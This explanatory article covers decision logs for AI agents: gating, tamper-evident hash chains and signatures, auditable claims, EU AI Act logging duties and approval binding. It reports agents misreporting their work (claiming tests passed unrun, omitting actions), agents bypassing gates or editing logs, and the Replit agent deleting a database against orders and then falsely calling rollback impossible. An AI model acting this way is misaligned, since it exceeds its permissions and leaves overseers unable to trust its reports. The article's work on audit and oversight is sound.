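# Decision logs for supervised AI agents: recording refused and executed actions, and making tampering detectable

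## Decision logs, gates and supervisors: the basics

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that takes actions through tools, such as sending payments, deleting files or emailing customers. A decision log is the ordered record of the actions an agent proposed, the decision on each of them, and what followed. A supervisor is whoever must judge the agent's conduct from these records, whether on the firm's own oversight staff or at a public regulator. Supervisors are rarely present when the agent acts, and some have good reason not to trust the firm's account of what happened. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic logging of events. But Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim, such as "every action is logged".

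Software engineers already use "decision log" in a narrower sense. Open Policy Agent is an open-source program that other software queries for rulings under a set of rules. Its documentation page *Decision Logs* gives a sample entry for a request to read the path "/salary/bob". The entry records the request, the revision of the rules in force, the ruling, the time and an identifier. It does not record whether the action was then carried out, which the supervisor of an agent that moves money also needs to know.

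### One payment from proposal to outcome

Suppose a bank has an agent that pays supplier invoices. An invoice arrives for 4,800 euros, and the agent proposes a payment, specifying the account, amount and reference. A language model only produces text, so another program, called the harness, has to turn the proposal into a call to the payment system. In *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the harness both carries out the model's tool calls and keeps the record of the run. This double role is awkward because the software whose conduct may later be in dispute usually keeps the only record.

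The harness passes the proposal to the gate, the component that checks each action before it takes effect. Before any check, the log receives an attempt entry. The gate then applies the bank's rules, such as a limit on the amount and a list of known payees, and allows the payment, refuses it or sends it to a person. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a proposed specification for such gates, also lets the gate modify an action or defer it until more information arrives. The record of a modified payment has to keep both the proposed and the modified versions.

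A gate helps only if the agent cannot bypass it. In the design in *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026), a separate connector holds the credentials for the target system and needs a current allowance from the gate before it acts, so the agent cannot call the target directly. The added delay can be small. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls for one gate. That gate stopped all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set, but it also wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, so a refusal is not in itself evidence that the agent misbehaved.

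Suppose the rules send the 4,800-euro payment to a member of staff, who can approve or refuse it. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) describes a person-in-the-loop option that treats no answer as a refusal. If she approves, the connector makes the payment. The log then receives an outcome entry that closes the attempt as executed, refused or failed. Metere's scheme writes three records for each irreversible action (the request, the decision, and the execution or error) and links them with a shared identifier. The bank's log has only two entries for each proposal because the outcome entry also records the decision.

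Over one day the agent proposes 1,000 payments:

| What happened | Proposals | Log entries |
|---|---|---|
| Payment executed | 960 | 1,920 |
| A rule refused it | 30 | 60 |
| A person refused it | 6 | 12 |
| It ended in an error | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The 960 include payments that a person approved. The four errors are payments that the gate allowed but the payment system could not complete, for example because a connection dropped. The 36 refusals are also logged, whereas a bank's list of completed payments would omit them. Similarly, the architecture in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) writes exactly one log entry for every decision and includes the reason for each denial.

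### Traces, dashboards and written reasoning

Firms that run agents already collect a lot of data about them, but handing over that data is not the same as providing a decision log.

A debugging trace follows a request through the parts of a system so that engineers can find faults. Engineers often keep only a sample of these traces. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling*, from the documentation of a widely used tracing toolkit, advises that when most requests succeed without trouble "you do not need 100% of your traces". That is sound advice for finding slow servers, but at the bank a uniform 5% sample would keep on average fewer than two of the day's 36 refusals. A product's decision log can also be incomplete. Open Policy Agent lets its users write rules that drop whole classes of decisions from the decision log, and under a rate limit it discards whatever exceeds the limit. It can also erase sensitive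 fields, in which case the entry lists the fields that are gone, but a dropped decision has no entry in which to note the omission.

A monitoring dashboard shows totals and alerts to the people running the system. It might show "36 refused today" without the entries a supervisor would need to check that figure. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) objects to the trust such tools require, since they assume that the operator can edit the logs and that a single party both produces and reads the data. This works well when an operator wants to fix its own system, but badly when the operator is a party to the dispute.

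Sources disagree about whether to log the model's written reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues log the action the model proposed but not the reasoning behind it, because reasoning text varies between model versions, raises privacy and property questions, and may fall under contracts that forbid logging it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to capture reasoning traces too, including the plans an agent rejected. Both positions seem defensible. Reasoning could help an investigator understand why an agent paid the wrong supplier, but it is the agent's own statement, as are the reports it writes afterwards. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares agents' reports with their session logs. One agent reported "All tests pass" without running a test, and another reported pushing changes to a remote server when the log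 contained no such command. Overall, the reports left out about nine in ten of the actions the agents executed. If the bank keeps such text at all, it should label it as the agent's account and never use it to fill in the field that records what was paid.

### A hash and a signature

Most of the safeguards for a log rest on two tools from cryptography.

A hash function takes data of any length and computes a short fingerprint from it. SHA-256, a common one, turns "hello" into 64 characters that begin 2cf24dba, and "Hello", with a capital, into 64 that begin 185f8db3. The US standards institute NIST calls such functions secure because nobody can feasibly find a message that fits a given fingerprint, or two messages that share one. So if the bank stores the hash of the entry for 4,800 euros and someone later changes the amount to 480, recomputing the hash gives a different result, which reveals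 the change.

That holds only if a forger who changes the entry can't also replace the stored hash, since replacing both would leave no mismatch to detect. This is why designers link the hashes of many entries together in hash chains and Merkle trees, and why it matters who holds a copy of the result.

A digital signature ties data to the holder of a secret key. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key with which anyone can check the signature. The arithmetic of one scheme, RSA, fits on a napkin if the numbers are absurdly small. Let the public key be the pair 33 and 3, let the private key be 7, and suppose that the hash of an entry is 4. To sign, the bank computes

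$$4^7 = 16{,}384,$$

which leaves a remainder of 16 on division by 33. The signature is 16. To check it, a supervisor computes

$$16^3 = 4{,}096,$$

which leaves a remainder of 4 on division by 33, the hash of the entry. If someone alters the entry so that its hash becomes 5, the old signature still gives 4 and the check fails. (Anyone can work out the private key from a number as small as 33. Real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, for which no practical method is known on today's computers.)

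A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed exactly this entry. It does not stop the holder from signing a different version later, which is a serious gap when the holder is the firm under examination.

### Who might alter or withhold the records

Whether a log is "tamper-proof" depends on who might tamper with it. Four parties could, and they differ a lot in what they can access.

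The most obvious tampering risk is the agent itself, if it has access to its own log files. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites a call from NIST's cybersecurity centre for logging that resists tampering by the agent systems themselves. It also says that an attacker who takes over an agent has a motive to tamper with the log, since this could erase the evidence of the takeover. Bindschaedler and colleagues assume an intruder who captures the agent's machine at some moment and can then edit, delete or reorder entries, or show different histories to different readers. Their system protects entries written before that moment. It cannot guarantee the integrity of later entries, and they do not claim that it does.

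Employees have ordinary motives for distorting records. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) cites a survey of 100 practitioners. Most of those who said record-keeping had changed their organisation thought the change was positive, but some described colleagues who adjusted the timing or content of records, put events into flattering categories, or falsified records.

The firm itself could also tamper with the log, since it owns the machines, the keys and usually the only copy. Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, an article about an open-source logging package, describes the simplest attack: the firm deletes an embarrassing day's entries and recomputes the hashes, which leaves a consistent file. The article's remedy is a witness outside the firm that periodically stores the number of entries and the latest hash. The package's developer plans to sell such a service, so he has a financial interest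 in this argument, but it follows from how hashes work.

| Who | What they could do | Safeguard | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Edit the log; act by a route around the gate | A log and credentials beyond its reach; a second writer, which keeps its own record of the same actions | False statements in the agent's own words |
| An intruder | Erase or rewrite old entries; add false ones | A hash chain, with its latest hash also held on another machine | Entries from after the break-in |
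| An employee | Change, backdate or mislabel entries | Append-only storage, where a correction is a new entry; signatures with personal keys | A false entry made at the proper time |
| The firm | Rewrite the log; show different versions to different readers; leave actions out | External commitment, a signed summary of the log in outside hands, against the first two; a second writer beyond the firm's control against the third | Actions that neither record covers; collusion with the outsider |

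The bank could withhold a flawless log without tampering with it, either by declining to produce it or by losing it. An outsider who holds a commitment to 2,000 entries could then show that the entries existed, but could not reconstruct their contents.

### Integrity, completeness and truth

A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries since they were written. It is complete if it records every action it should. Its content is true if the entries match what happened. Vendors' claims about audit trails tend to treat these properties as the same, but a log can have any one of them without the others.

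Hashes and signatures help establish a log's integrity. Nian and colleagues grade integrity on four levels: no protection, append-only storage, hash chains and signed entries. Even the highest level doesn't show that the log is complete. Zhao gives a constructed example in which an agent's signed, hash-chained log passes verification and lists three external emails, but the mail gateway recorded four from the same account. The fourth may not be the agent's, since a person could have used the account. Financial auditors have long made a similar distinction between whether the recorded events occurred and whether the books include every event.

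The bank's own totals are only a weak test of whether the log is complete. If one outcome entry is missing, the log holds 1,999 entries instead of 2,000, and one attempt has no recorded outcome. But if the harness made a 1,001st payment and wrote neither entry for it, the log would still hold 2,000 entries, with every attempt paired with an outcome. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from the goals of their recorder, which protects only the events that reach it.

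Such gaps can arise without anyone tampering with the log. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, unmodified. When the model sent several tool calls in one reply, the harness refused the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the refusal. In 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model, the records were missing refused replies of this kind or one other kind. These records all looked orderly, and the researchers found the gaps only because they had kept a separate log outside the harness.

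It is harder still to establish that an entry is true, because it can be false when it is first written. Suppose the bank's harness records that a named employee approved a payment at 14:02, when she never saw it. Every later check on that entry will succeed, because the hash and the signature protect a false entry just as they would a true one. Dai and colleagues tested this by giving aider, another coding harness, a hash chain over its own record and making it write false entries as it ran. The chain verified in all 28 runs, including 14 in which aider left out the model's reply and 14 in which it inserted a sentence the model had never produced.

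Brandes reaches the same conclusion about records of decisions in general. Software can check whether a record has the required form, but a false record passes every such check, so a reader needs outside evidence to establish that a record is true. For the 14:02 approval, that evidence might be a log from the bank's approval system, kept by people who do not run the agent. Brandes also distinguishes between whether a record is true and whether the decision it describes was good. If the bank's rules allow a payment to a fraudster, and the log accurately records the proposal, the rules in force and the transfer, then the log is true and the rules need fixing.

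## What a supervisor has to establish from the records

A supervisor who receives the bank's log for one day has to establish from its 2,000 entries what the agent did, which rules applied and in which version, who approved the payments that needed approval, what the gate or the staff refused, whether the safeguard worked, and whether the log covers everything. No single record is enough to establish all six, and most of the answers are more trustworthy when someone outside the agent's own team wrote the record.

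| Question | Record that answers it at the bank | Who should write it |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | The ledger of payments, with payee, amount and time | The payment system |
| Which rule and version applied? | The text of every version of the rules, and the version behind each decision | The owners of the rules keep the text; the gate notes the version |
| Who approved it? | An approval for that payee and amount, from before the payment | The system where staff sign in to approve |
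| What did the gate or the staff refuse? | Each refused proposal, with the reason | The gate for refusals by rule; the approval system for refusals by a person |
| Did the safeguard work? | The refusals set against the ledger, and the executed payments checked again under that day's rules | The gate and the payment system supply the records; the supervisor compares them |
| Is the account whole? | A second record of the same payments | A second writer outside the agent's team |

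To find out whether the refusals held, the supervisor looks in the ledger for each of the 36 refused payments and should find none. To find out whether the gate let through anything it should have stopped, she applies the rules in force that day to the 960 executed payments, which she can do only if the bank kept the old text. Comparing totals is not enough for either check, because if the ledger contains one payment that the gate refused and lacks one that the log lists as executed, both records still show 960.

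Missing refusals are also harder to detect than missing payments. An executed payment appears in the ledger whoever sent it, so a supervisor can catch one that is missing from the log, but a refused payment leaves no ledger entry. If the agent's team also runs the gate, there may be no outside record that could expose a missing refusal. Zhao sets out the evidence that would settle each of six claims firms commonly make about their agents, such as "every external action is logged" and "our logs are complete and tamper-proof", but none of the six is about refusals.

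Firms often offer weaker evidence of approvals and safeguards than the table requires. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes teams that point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. Better evidence would be the reviewer's name, their authority to decide, the event that triggers their involvement, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

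### Turning a statement into an auditable claim

Even with the right records, a supervisor needs to know what would settle the question. Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable when it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, and the rule for deciding. The records must be obtainable, and the claim must name who writes them. "Our agent is safe" does not meet this definition because it specifies none of these things.

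Zhao adapts the definition from ISAE 3000, an international standard for engagements in which an independent practitioner checks a firm's statement. Before accepting the work, the practitioner asks whether there are suitable criteria and whether she can obtain the evidence. For agents too, it matters that the criteria are set before the records are examined, because a firm that has already seen the records can argue for whichever meaning of "approves" the records satisfy.

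Zhao's example is a firm whose agent summarises a folder of documents and emails them. The firm states that "a person approves every external email", without naming a policy, a period or a record. Zhao rewrites the statement as follows:

| Element | The rewritten claim |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3: every email with an attachment that leaves the firm must fall within a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's hash, and that a signed-in person approved before sending |
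| Actions and period | Emails with attachments that the agent sent to external addresses from 1 to 31 March 2026 |
| Records and writers | The agent's own log; the grant log, by the authorisation server; the delivery log, by the mail gateway |
| Decision rule | One violation contradicts the claim; complete coverage and no violation support it; anything else leaves it undecidable |

A grant is a permission to carry out certain actions, and the authorisation server is the software that issues and logs grants. The mail gateway is the server that every external email must pass through. Other teams at the firm export the grant log and the delivery log, so the team that runs the agent controls only one of the three records.

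The rewriting also narrows the statement. The new claim excludes emails without attachments, allows one approval to cover a batch of documents to the same recipient, and applies to only one version of the policy. Zhao points this out, and some narrowing is probably unavoidable, but a supervisor should check which cases the new claim leaves out. For example, an agent could paste a confidential document into the body of an email without breaking P-7.

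### Supported, contradicted or undecidable

An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action in scope met a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records establish that an authentic action in scope broke the policy. It is supported if each action conformed and there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

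When the violation is the absence of something required, such as an approval, a log that contains no approval proves the violation only if the log is complete for the period in question. If the log has gaps, the approval may have been given and its record lost.

The verdicts are asymmetric because the claim covers every payment. Suppose the bank claims that all 960 executed payments complied with its rules. A single payment to an account that the rules exclude refutes the claim, but finding that 959 payments complied doesn't prove it, because the last one might not have. Sampling doesn't help much. If one payment broke the rules, a random sample of 50 would include it only about 5% of the time.

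Zhao compares two versions of March with identical records. In one, the agent sent only approved emails. In the other, it also sent an unapproved email that left no trace in the records the auditor reads. Any decision rule that uses only those records must return the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second version and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so a sound rule can only return "undecidable". It follows that a sealed log cannot show its own completeness. Records can, however, establish a violation. If they show that the agent sent an email, and a complete grant log contains no grant for it, the claim that the agent sent only approved emails is false in every version of March that fits the records.

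This reasoning depends on the assumptions that the audited firm may omit actions from its records but never invents them, and that the other writers are accurate and outside the firm's control. The assumption about inventions is generous, given that Dai and colleagues got a harness to write false entries into its own log. It probably does little to weaken findings of contradiction, since a firm has no obvious reason to invent its own violations, although an employee with a grudge might. The assumption about the other writers matters more. At the bank, the payment system and the agent may have different managers who report to the same director, and a supervisor who distrusts the whole firm would want a record kept outside it.

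"Every" may also be too strict a standard. Zhao deliberately leaves out sampling and materiality, the auditor's judgement of which errors are large enough to matter, so one bad payment in a thousand gets the same verdict as three hundred. The supervisor should therefore ask for the number of exceptions and the sums involved along with the verdict. A firm that expects occasional failures could also make a weaker claim, for example that at most one payment in a hundred lacked a required approval. A single exception would not disprove that claim, and a large random sample could support it if the supervisor draws the sample from a complete list of payments.

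### The email case

Zhao invented the records in the email case for teaching and ran no agent, so the case illustrates the method without testing it. (A real test, Zhao suggests, would plant known violations in a complete set of records, delete parts of it, and count the correct and incorrect verdicts.)

An auditor who has only the agent's configuration can conclude that the agent has more freedom than it needs, because it can email any domain although the job involves a single outside lawyer. The configuration also includes an approval step. But it shows only what the agent could do and contains no emails, so the auditor can't tell from it whether the claim about March is true.

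With all three logs, the auditor can check individual emails. For the email labelled tx-19, the authorisation server recorded at 10:02:11 that a user, Alvarez, approved a grant for a particular recipient and attachment. The gateway recorded delivery to that recipient four seconds later, and the hash it computed from the delivered attachment matches the one in the grant. Three separately written records agree, so this email met P-7. To establish the claim about the whole month, the auditor still has to find a match for every other delivery.

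On 6 March the agent sent email tx-23, with an attachment, to a press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation under Alvarez's account in the agent's chat window, but the confirmation does not include a reference to a grant. The authorisation server's log is complete for the period when a grant could have been issued and contains none that covers the email, so this email alone contradicts the March claim.

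Alvarez may well have clicked "yes" and meant it, but the agent's own interface recorded the click, so the evidence of permission comes from the party under examination. Zhao cites a draft on agent identity from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Under that draft, a confirmation in a local interface does not count as authorisation unless it is tied to a grant from the authorisation server. The rule that every such email needs a grant comes from P-7, and another firm could adopt a looser policy. The firm's original statement that a person approves every external email might be true of tx-23, but the records cannot establish it, because nothing outside the agent's control shows that a person approved that recipient and that attachment.

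Even a proper grant does not show what Alvarez understood when approving, and the verdict does not settle who is legally responsible. The remedy need not be a separate approval for each email. Zhao notes that approving actions one at a time may encourage automation bias, the habit of accepting whatever the machine proposes, whereas a grant for a defined batch can be checked just as well.

Email tx-31 is undecidable because the agent's log names no grant and lacks the identifier that would link the email to other records, and the authorisation server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration. A grant may have existed, so reporting a violation would be an error, and Zhao treats the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure. This seems fair to an honest firm, but it gives a dishonest firm a reason to lose its logs, because a verdict of "undecidable" looks better than "contradicted".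 Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when a record is missing, but the firm bears none of it if the supervisor attaches no consequence to an undecidable verdict.

The records also don't show whether the fourth email, which is missing from the signed log, broke P-7. It had an attachment and no grant, so it did if the agent sent it, but a person using the same account could have sent it instead. An identifier for the sending program in the gateway's log would settle this. Nobody outside the firm holds a checkpoint, a signed summary of the agent's log, so the chain could have been rewritten even though its signatures are valid.

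Without tx-23, the auditor could not determine whether the March claim was true. The auditor would list in the report what to record next time, which is the linking identifier on every email, the sending program at the gateway, and a checkpoint of the agent's log held by an outside party.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act takes a much more general approach. According to the copy of the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, the automatic logs of a high-risk system must run over its whole lifetime and cover events relevant to three purposes:

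- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification;
- helping the provider, the firm that develops the system or has it developed, to monitor it after release;
- helping the deployer, the firm that uses the system, to monitor its operation.

Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* gives examples such as scoring credit applications, filtering CVs, pricing insurance and triaging emergency calls. Paying supplier invoices resembles none of these, so the bank in the running example may have no duty under Article 12. It would probably have one if the same agent began deciding who gets a loan.

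Article 19 requires providers to keep logs for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. This duty covers only logs under the deployer's control. A firm that rents an agent from a vendor may control very few of them, in which case the supervisor has to go to the provider for the logs. According to Help Net Security, financial firms can keep these logs as part of the records they already maintain under financial law. IAPP warns that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often cannot prove that the policies cover the AI system in question, or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs.

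None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring and recruitment. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moves the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. It does not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26.

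Two provisions of the Omnibus could also keep some systems outside these rules. A high-risk system already on the market or in service before the relevant start date falls under them only if its design later changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A firm that launches an agent in November 2027 and later replaces its underlying model would have to judge whether the replacement is such a change. For some Annex I products, the European Commission may also limit how certain articles, including 12 and 19, apply where sector-specific law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where these limits apply.

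Article 12 prescribes no format for logs and lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those systems must record at least when each use began and ended, the reference database, the people who verified the result, and the input data for any search that found a match. appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data all other systems should record.

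Article 12 also does not mention refused actions, whereas some rules for securities trading explicitly require records of rejected orders. A supervisor could still argue that Article 12's stated purposes for logging cover many refusals. If the gate stops twenty payments to the same unknown account in an hour, that is surely relevant to whether the system presents a risk. But the provider decides first, when it designs the log, and a provider that reads the purposes narrowly could leave out refusals that looked routine at the time.

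The article also does not mention tampering, so a firm could satisfy its wording with a database that any administrator can edit without leaving a trace.

### Two standards that may fill the gaps

Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail, but they are late. According to a recital in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), the delay is one reason compliance turned out to be more burdensome than expected.

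Two standards deal with logging. The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 describes common capabilities and requirements for logging in AI systems, and a model of the information in the logs. The European standard prEN 18229-1 builds on it. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), the international standard provides the technical foundation, and the European one maps it onto the AI Act. This mapping creates a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume that a firm following the European standard meets the corresponding requirements of the Act.

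Neither standard was final in late September 2026, though ISO/IEC 24970 was closer. Zhao lists it as a final draft that has been at stage 50.20, ISO's last vote, since 28 August. The European draft went out for comment on 28 May, and by 29 September its official status was "under approval". *prEN 18229-1*, the draft's entry in the catalogue of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, gives 30 May 2027 as the planned publication date. If that date holds, firms with Annex III systems will have about six months to adapt before their duties begin.

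The contents list in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the May draft itself, suggests that the draft is more detailed than the Act, with sections on identifying the events to log, on storage and retention, and on log protection. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition, also lists a table of traceability levels and a summary table of events to log. No heading in either edition mentions refused actions, though a requirement to record them could still appear under the events that indicate risk.

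### Whether meeting Article 12 is enough

Article 12 does not require that outsiders be able to verify a firm's logs, though some people who work on logging read that requirement into it. Futurium's *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a community post on a European Commission website, argues that the records only matter when someone outside the firm tries to use them. That person needs to be able to check the log without trusting the firm, so the post concludes that the Act really requires proof. The Help Net Security article reaches a similar view and recommends signing every action with a key that the agent does not hold. Both authors have built tools that do what they recommend. Their account of what a supervisor needs is still persuasive, even though the law does not demand it.

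A better defence of the article is that it has to cover CV filters and medical devices as well as agents, so it could hardly list the right record for every claim a firm might make. Instead, it sets three purposes for logging and leaves the detail to standards and to the guidelines that the Commission has to issue on applying Articles 8 to 15. On this view, a firm that logs conscientiously for those purposes will have most of what a supervisor needs.

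The email firm shows why Zhao's objection, that Article 12 doesn't name the records needed to settle a given claim, still holds. Suppose the firm keeps only the agent's own log, which records every email automatically, serves the three purposes as far as anyone can tell from reading it, and is stored for six months. The firm would have a good case that it complies. The log would show tx-23 with a confirmation from Alvarez and nothing obviously wrong, but the fourth email would be missing. A supervisor with only this log could neither support nor contradict the claim about March.

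Adding the grant log and the delivery log would let her reach a verdict, but Article 12 does not specifically require either. The logs could also be gone by the time she needs them. The Futurium post describes a hypothetical dispute eighteen months after the event, and a firm that kept its logs for only the six-month minimum would have deleted them a year before that dispute.

So a firm can meet Article 12 even if nobody is able to check what it says about its agent. More detailed standards would narrow this gap but are unlikely to close it. A standard can set the same log fields for every firm, but the records that settle a claim depend on what the firm has claimed. Zhao judges that current guidance does not name the records that would settle such claims, though this judgement does not cover the two logging standards, whose drafts Zhao could not obtain. Zhao proposes that guidance should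 at least require each deployment to name a second writer for every class of consequential action and to compare the two records routinely.

Zhao advises operators to put each public claim into auditable form before publishing it, and advises auditors to agree on the decision rule with the operator before looking at any records. A bank, for example, could write that in October 2026, under version 12 of its payment rules, a signed-in employee approved the payee and amount of every payment over 4,000 euros before it went out. It could also state that the approval system and the ledger hold the records. Writing this down before launch would show the bank whether its approval system stores the payee and amount, while there is still time to add them.

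## What each entry should contain and who should write it

Once the bank has decided which claims it wants to be able to prove, it can work out what to put in each entry. A good starting list is the eight fields that Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder uses to describe every action, each covering a question that people tend to argue about after something goes wrong. The last column of the table, which is not from their paper, suggests which component at the bank should supply the information.

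| Field | What it contains | Dispute it settles | Best source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | The tool and arguments the model proposed | Did the agent ask for this payment? | The gate, from the request it received |
| Policy evaluation | The rules checked, their verdicts and their version | Did the rules in force allow it? | The gate |
| Human approval | Who approved, when, and the text on their screen | Did a person agree to this payment? | The approval system |
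| Execution | The exact call sent to the tool | Did the bank send what the agent proposed? | The connector |
| Effects | The response, change or error that followed | Did the money move? | The payment system |
| Context provenance | Hashes of the documents the agent retrieved, the earlier tool outputs it used, and whether the system was a test or a live one | Did a forged invoice lead to the payment? | The harness |
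| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent's program, tool wrappers and loaded packages | Which software made the mistake? | The system that installs the software |
| Delegation provenance | The agent that requested the action, a link to its own log, and the authority it passed on | Whose agent asked for this? | The requesting side, in a signed token |

Each entry needs separate fields for intent and execution because software can change a call after the model proposes it. If the log contained only the executed call, nobody could tell whether a wrong amount came from the model or from a bug in the harness. The effects field should contain the payment system's own response, because the agent may misread or misreport it.

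Context provenance is the weakest field. The gate receives the call but not the documents the model read beforehand, so the bank has to rely on the harness to list them unless it routes document retrieval through a separate component too. The list of code hashes also omits the model, and a vendor can update a hosted model without changing anything on the bank's machines. Zhao includes the model's identifier among the records needed to show that the deployed agent is the documented one, and the bank should log it too.

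### One payment written out

The recorder puts all eight fields into one record, which it can't complete until the action is over. The bank splits them between an attempt entry and an outcome entry, so that the log contains something before any money moves. Here is the pair for the 4,800-euro invoice, with invented values:

| Field | Attempt entry | Outcome entry |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number and format version | 833, format 1 | 841, format 1 |
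| Time | 5 October 2026, 10:15:07 | 5 October 2026, 10:19:42 |
| Payment identifier | pay-0417 | pay-0417 |
| Agent and model | invoice-agent 3.2, with the model's version | – |
| Intent | Send payment: Müller Druck GmbH, account DE89 3704 0044 0532 0130 00, 480000 cents, EUR, reference INV-2291 | – |
| Context | Hash of the invoice file; live system | – |
| Code | Hashes of the agent's program and payment tool | – |
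| Delegation | None; daily job started by the accounts team | – |
| Policy evaluation | – | Rules version 12: over 4,000 euros, so ask a person |
| Human approval | – | J. Keller, 10:19:30; the text she saw; her signed approval of the payee, account, amount and reference |
| Execution | – | Send payment, with all the arguments as sent |
| Effects | – | Accepted by the payment system, receipt PS-77120 |
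| Result | – | Executed |
| Previous entry's hash | Hash of entry 832 | Hash of entry 840 |
| Signature | The gate's | The gate's |

Seven other entries arrived while Keller was deciding, so the two halves need a shared identifier. The outcome entry repeats the arguments in full so a reader can compare what the agent proposed with what the connector sent.

### Why the payee and amount belong in the log

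The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) draft on agent identity that Zhao cites in the email case is known as AIMS. An earlier version from June, Kasselman (2026), in *AI-Auth*, gives the minimum contents of an audit record:

- the agent's authenticated identifier;
- the user or system it acts for, if any;
- the tool or resource;
- the action requested and the decision on it;
- the time and an identifier that links related records;
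- any assessment of risk that influenced the decision;
- any later withdrawal of access or other remedy, and its cause.

Zhao points out that the seven minimum fields in AIMS omit the arguments that determine an action's effect, such as the recipient. A record with all seven fields could therefore look the same for a payment of 48 euros to a florist and one of 48,000 euros to a fraudster. "Action requested" could be read to include the arguments, but the list doesn't require that, and a developer in a hurry will probably log only the tool's name.

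The omission is odd because the draft protects arguments elsewhere. It describes transaction tokens, short-lived permissions for one transaction that an attacker cannot reuse with a different amount. A bank that followed the draft could check the amount before paying without recording it.

Products also differ on whether they record details such as the payee and amount. According to *Managing Audit and Compliance*, from the software vendor Solace, its records of security decisions deliberately exclude tool arguments, prompts and other user content. A Microsoft toolkit has set fields for the decision and the resource but puts other details in free-form metadata, so each developer decides whether to record the amount. Without the payee and amount, the log can't settle a dispute over who was paid or how much. Privacy is a fair reason for caution, but the bank can encrypt these details instead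 of leaving them out.

### Tying an approval to one payment

Suppose Keller approves 480 euros for a stationer, and the log contains only her name and the time. If a compromised agent then sends 4,800 euros to a different account, her approval appears to cover that payment as well. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore recommend that the approval field carry a signature or token that ties the approver to the specific action. At the bank, this could work as follows:

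1. The approval system builds the text on Keller's screen from the arguments that the gate received. It does not use a summary by the agent, which could show her a different amount.
2. When she approves, the system hashes the payee, account, amount and reference. It signs that hash together with her identity, an expiry time and a number that works only once.
3. Just before paying, the connector hashes the arguments it is about to send. It refuses the payment if the hashes differ, if the approval has expired, or if someone has already used the number.
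4. The gate puts the signed approval and the text Keller saw into the outcome entry.

The single-use number matters because without it one genuine approval could pay the same invoice twice.

The approved values have to appear in a record that the agent's team does not control, for the same reason Zhao gives about the two versions of March. If the approval system leaves out the amount, its records would be the same whether Keller approved 4,800 euros or 480, so they cannot show that she approved the amount the bank paid.

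Verifying who instructed the agent doesn't show which actions that person approved. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that verifies a cryptographic code on each user's message and requires every tool call to cite the latest verified message. This prevents an outsider from gaining the owner's authority by sending an email that claims to come from her. But if the agent follows a planted instruction while Keller is the active user, it acts with her permissions, and only the gateway's limits on arguments and call rates restrain it. Her verified message asking the agent to deal with today's invoices doesn't show that she approved 4,800 euros for this printer.

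The IETF draft describes a promising way to get approvals, in which the authorisation server can send a request to the user's phone so that the agent never handles her credentials. According to the draft, however, the protocol envisaged for this is better suited to requests at the start of a task than to confirmations partway through, which are what the bank needs. Zhao suggests that a future profile of AIMS, a more specific set of rules for using it, could tie each approval to the exact arguments of the approved action.

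### Why the agent should not write the entry

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, told an AI coding agent from the software company Replit not to make any changes. According to Fortune (2025), the agent then deleted records on more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies. It later described what it had done, and Lemkin posted its messages online.

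| What the agent reported | Other evidence |
|---|---|
| It had deleted the live database | Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from it |
| A rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version | Lemkin tried the rollback and it worked |
| It had "panicked" at empty query results and run commands without permission | Press accounts give no source except the agent's own messages |

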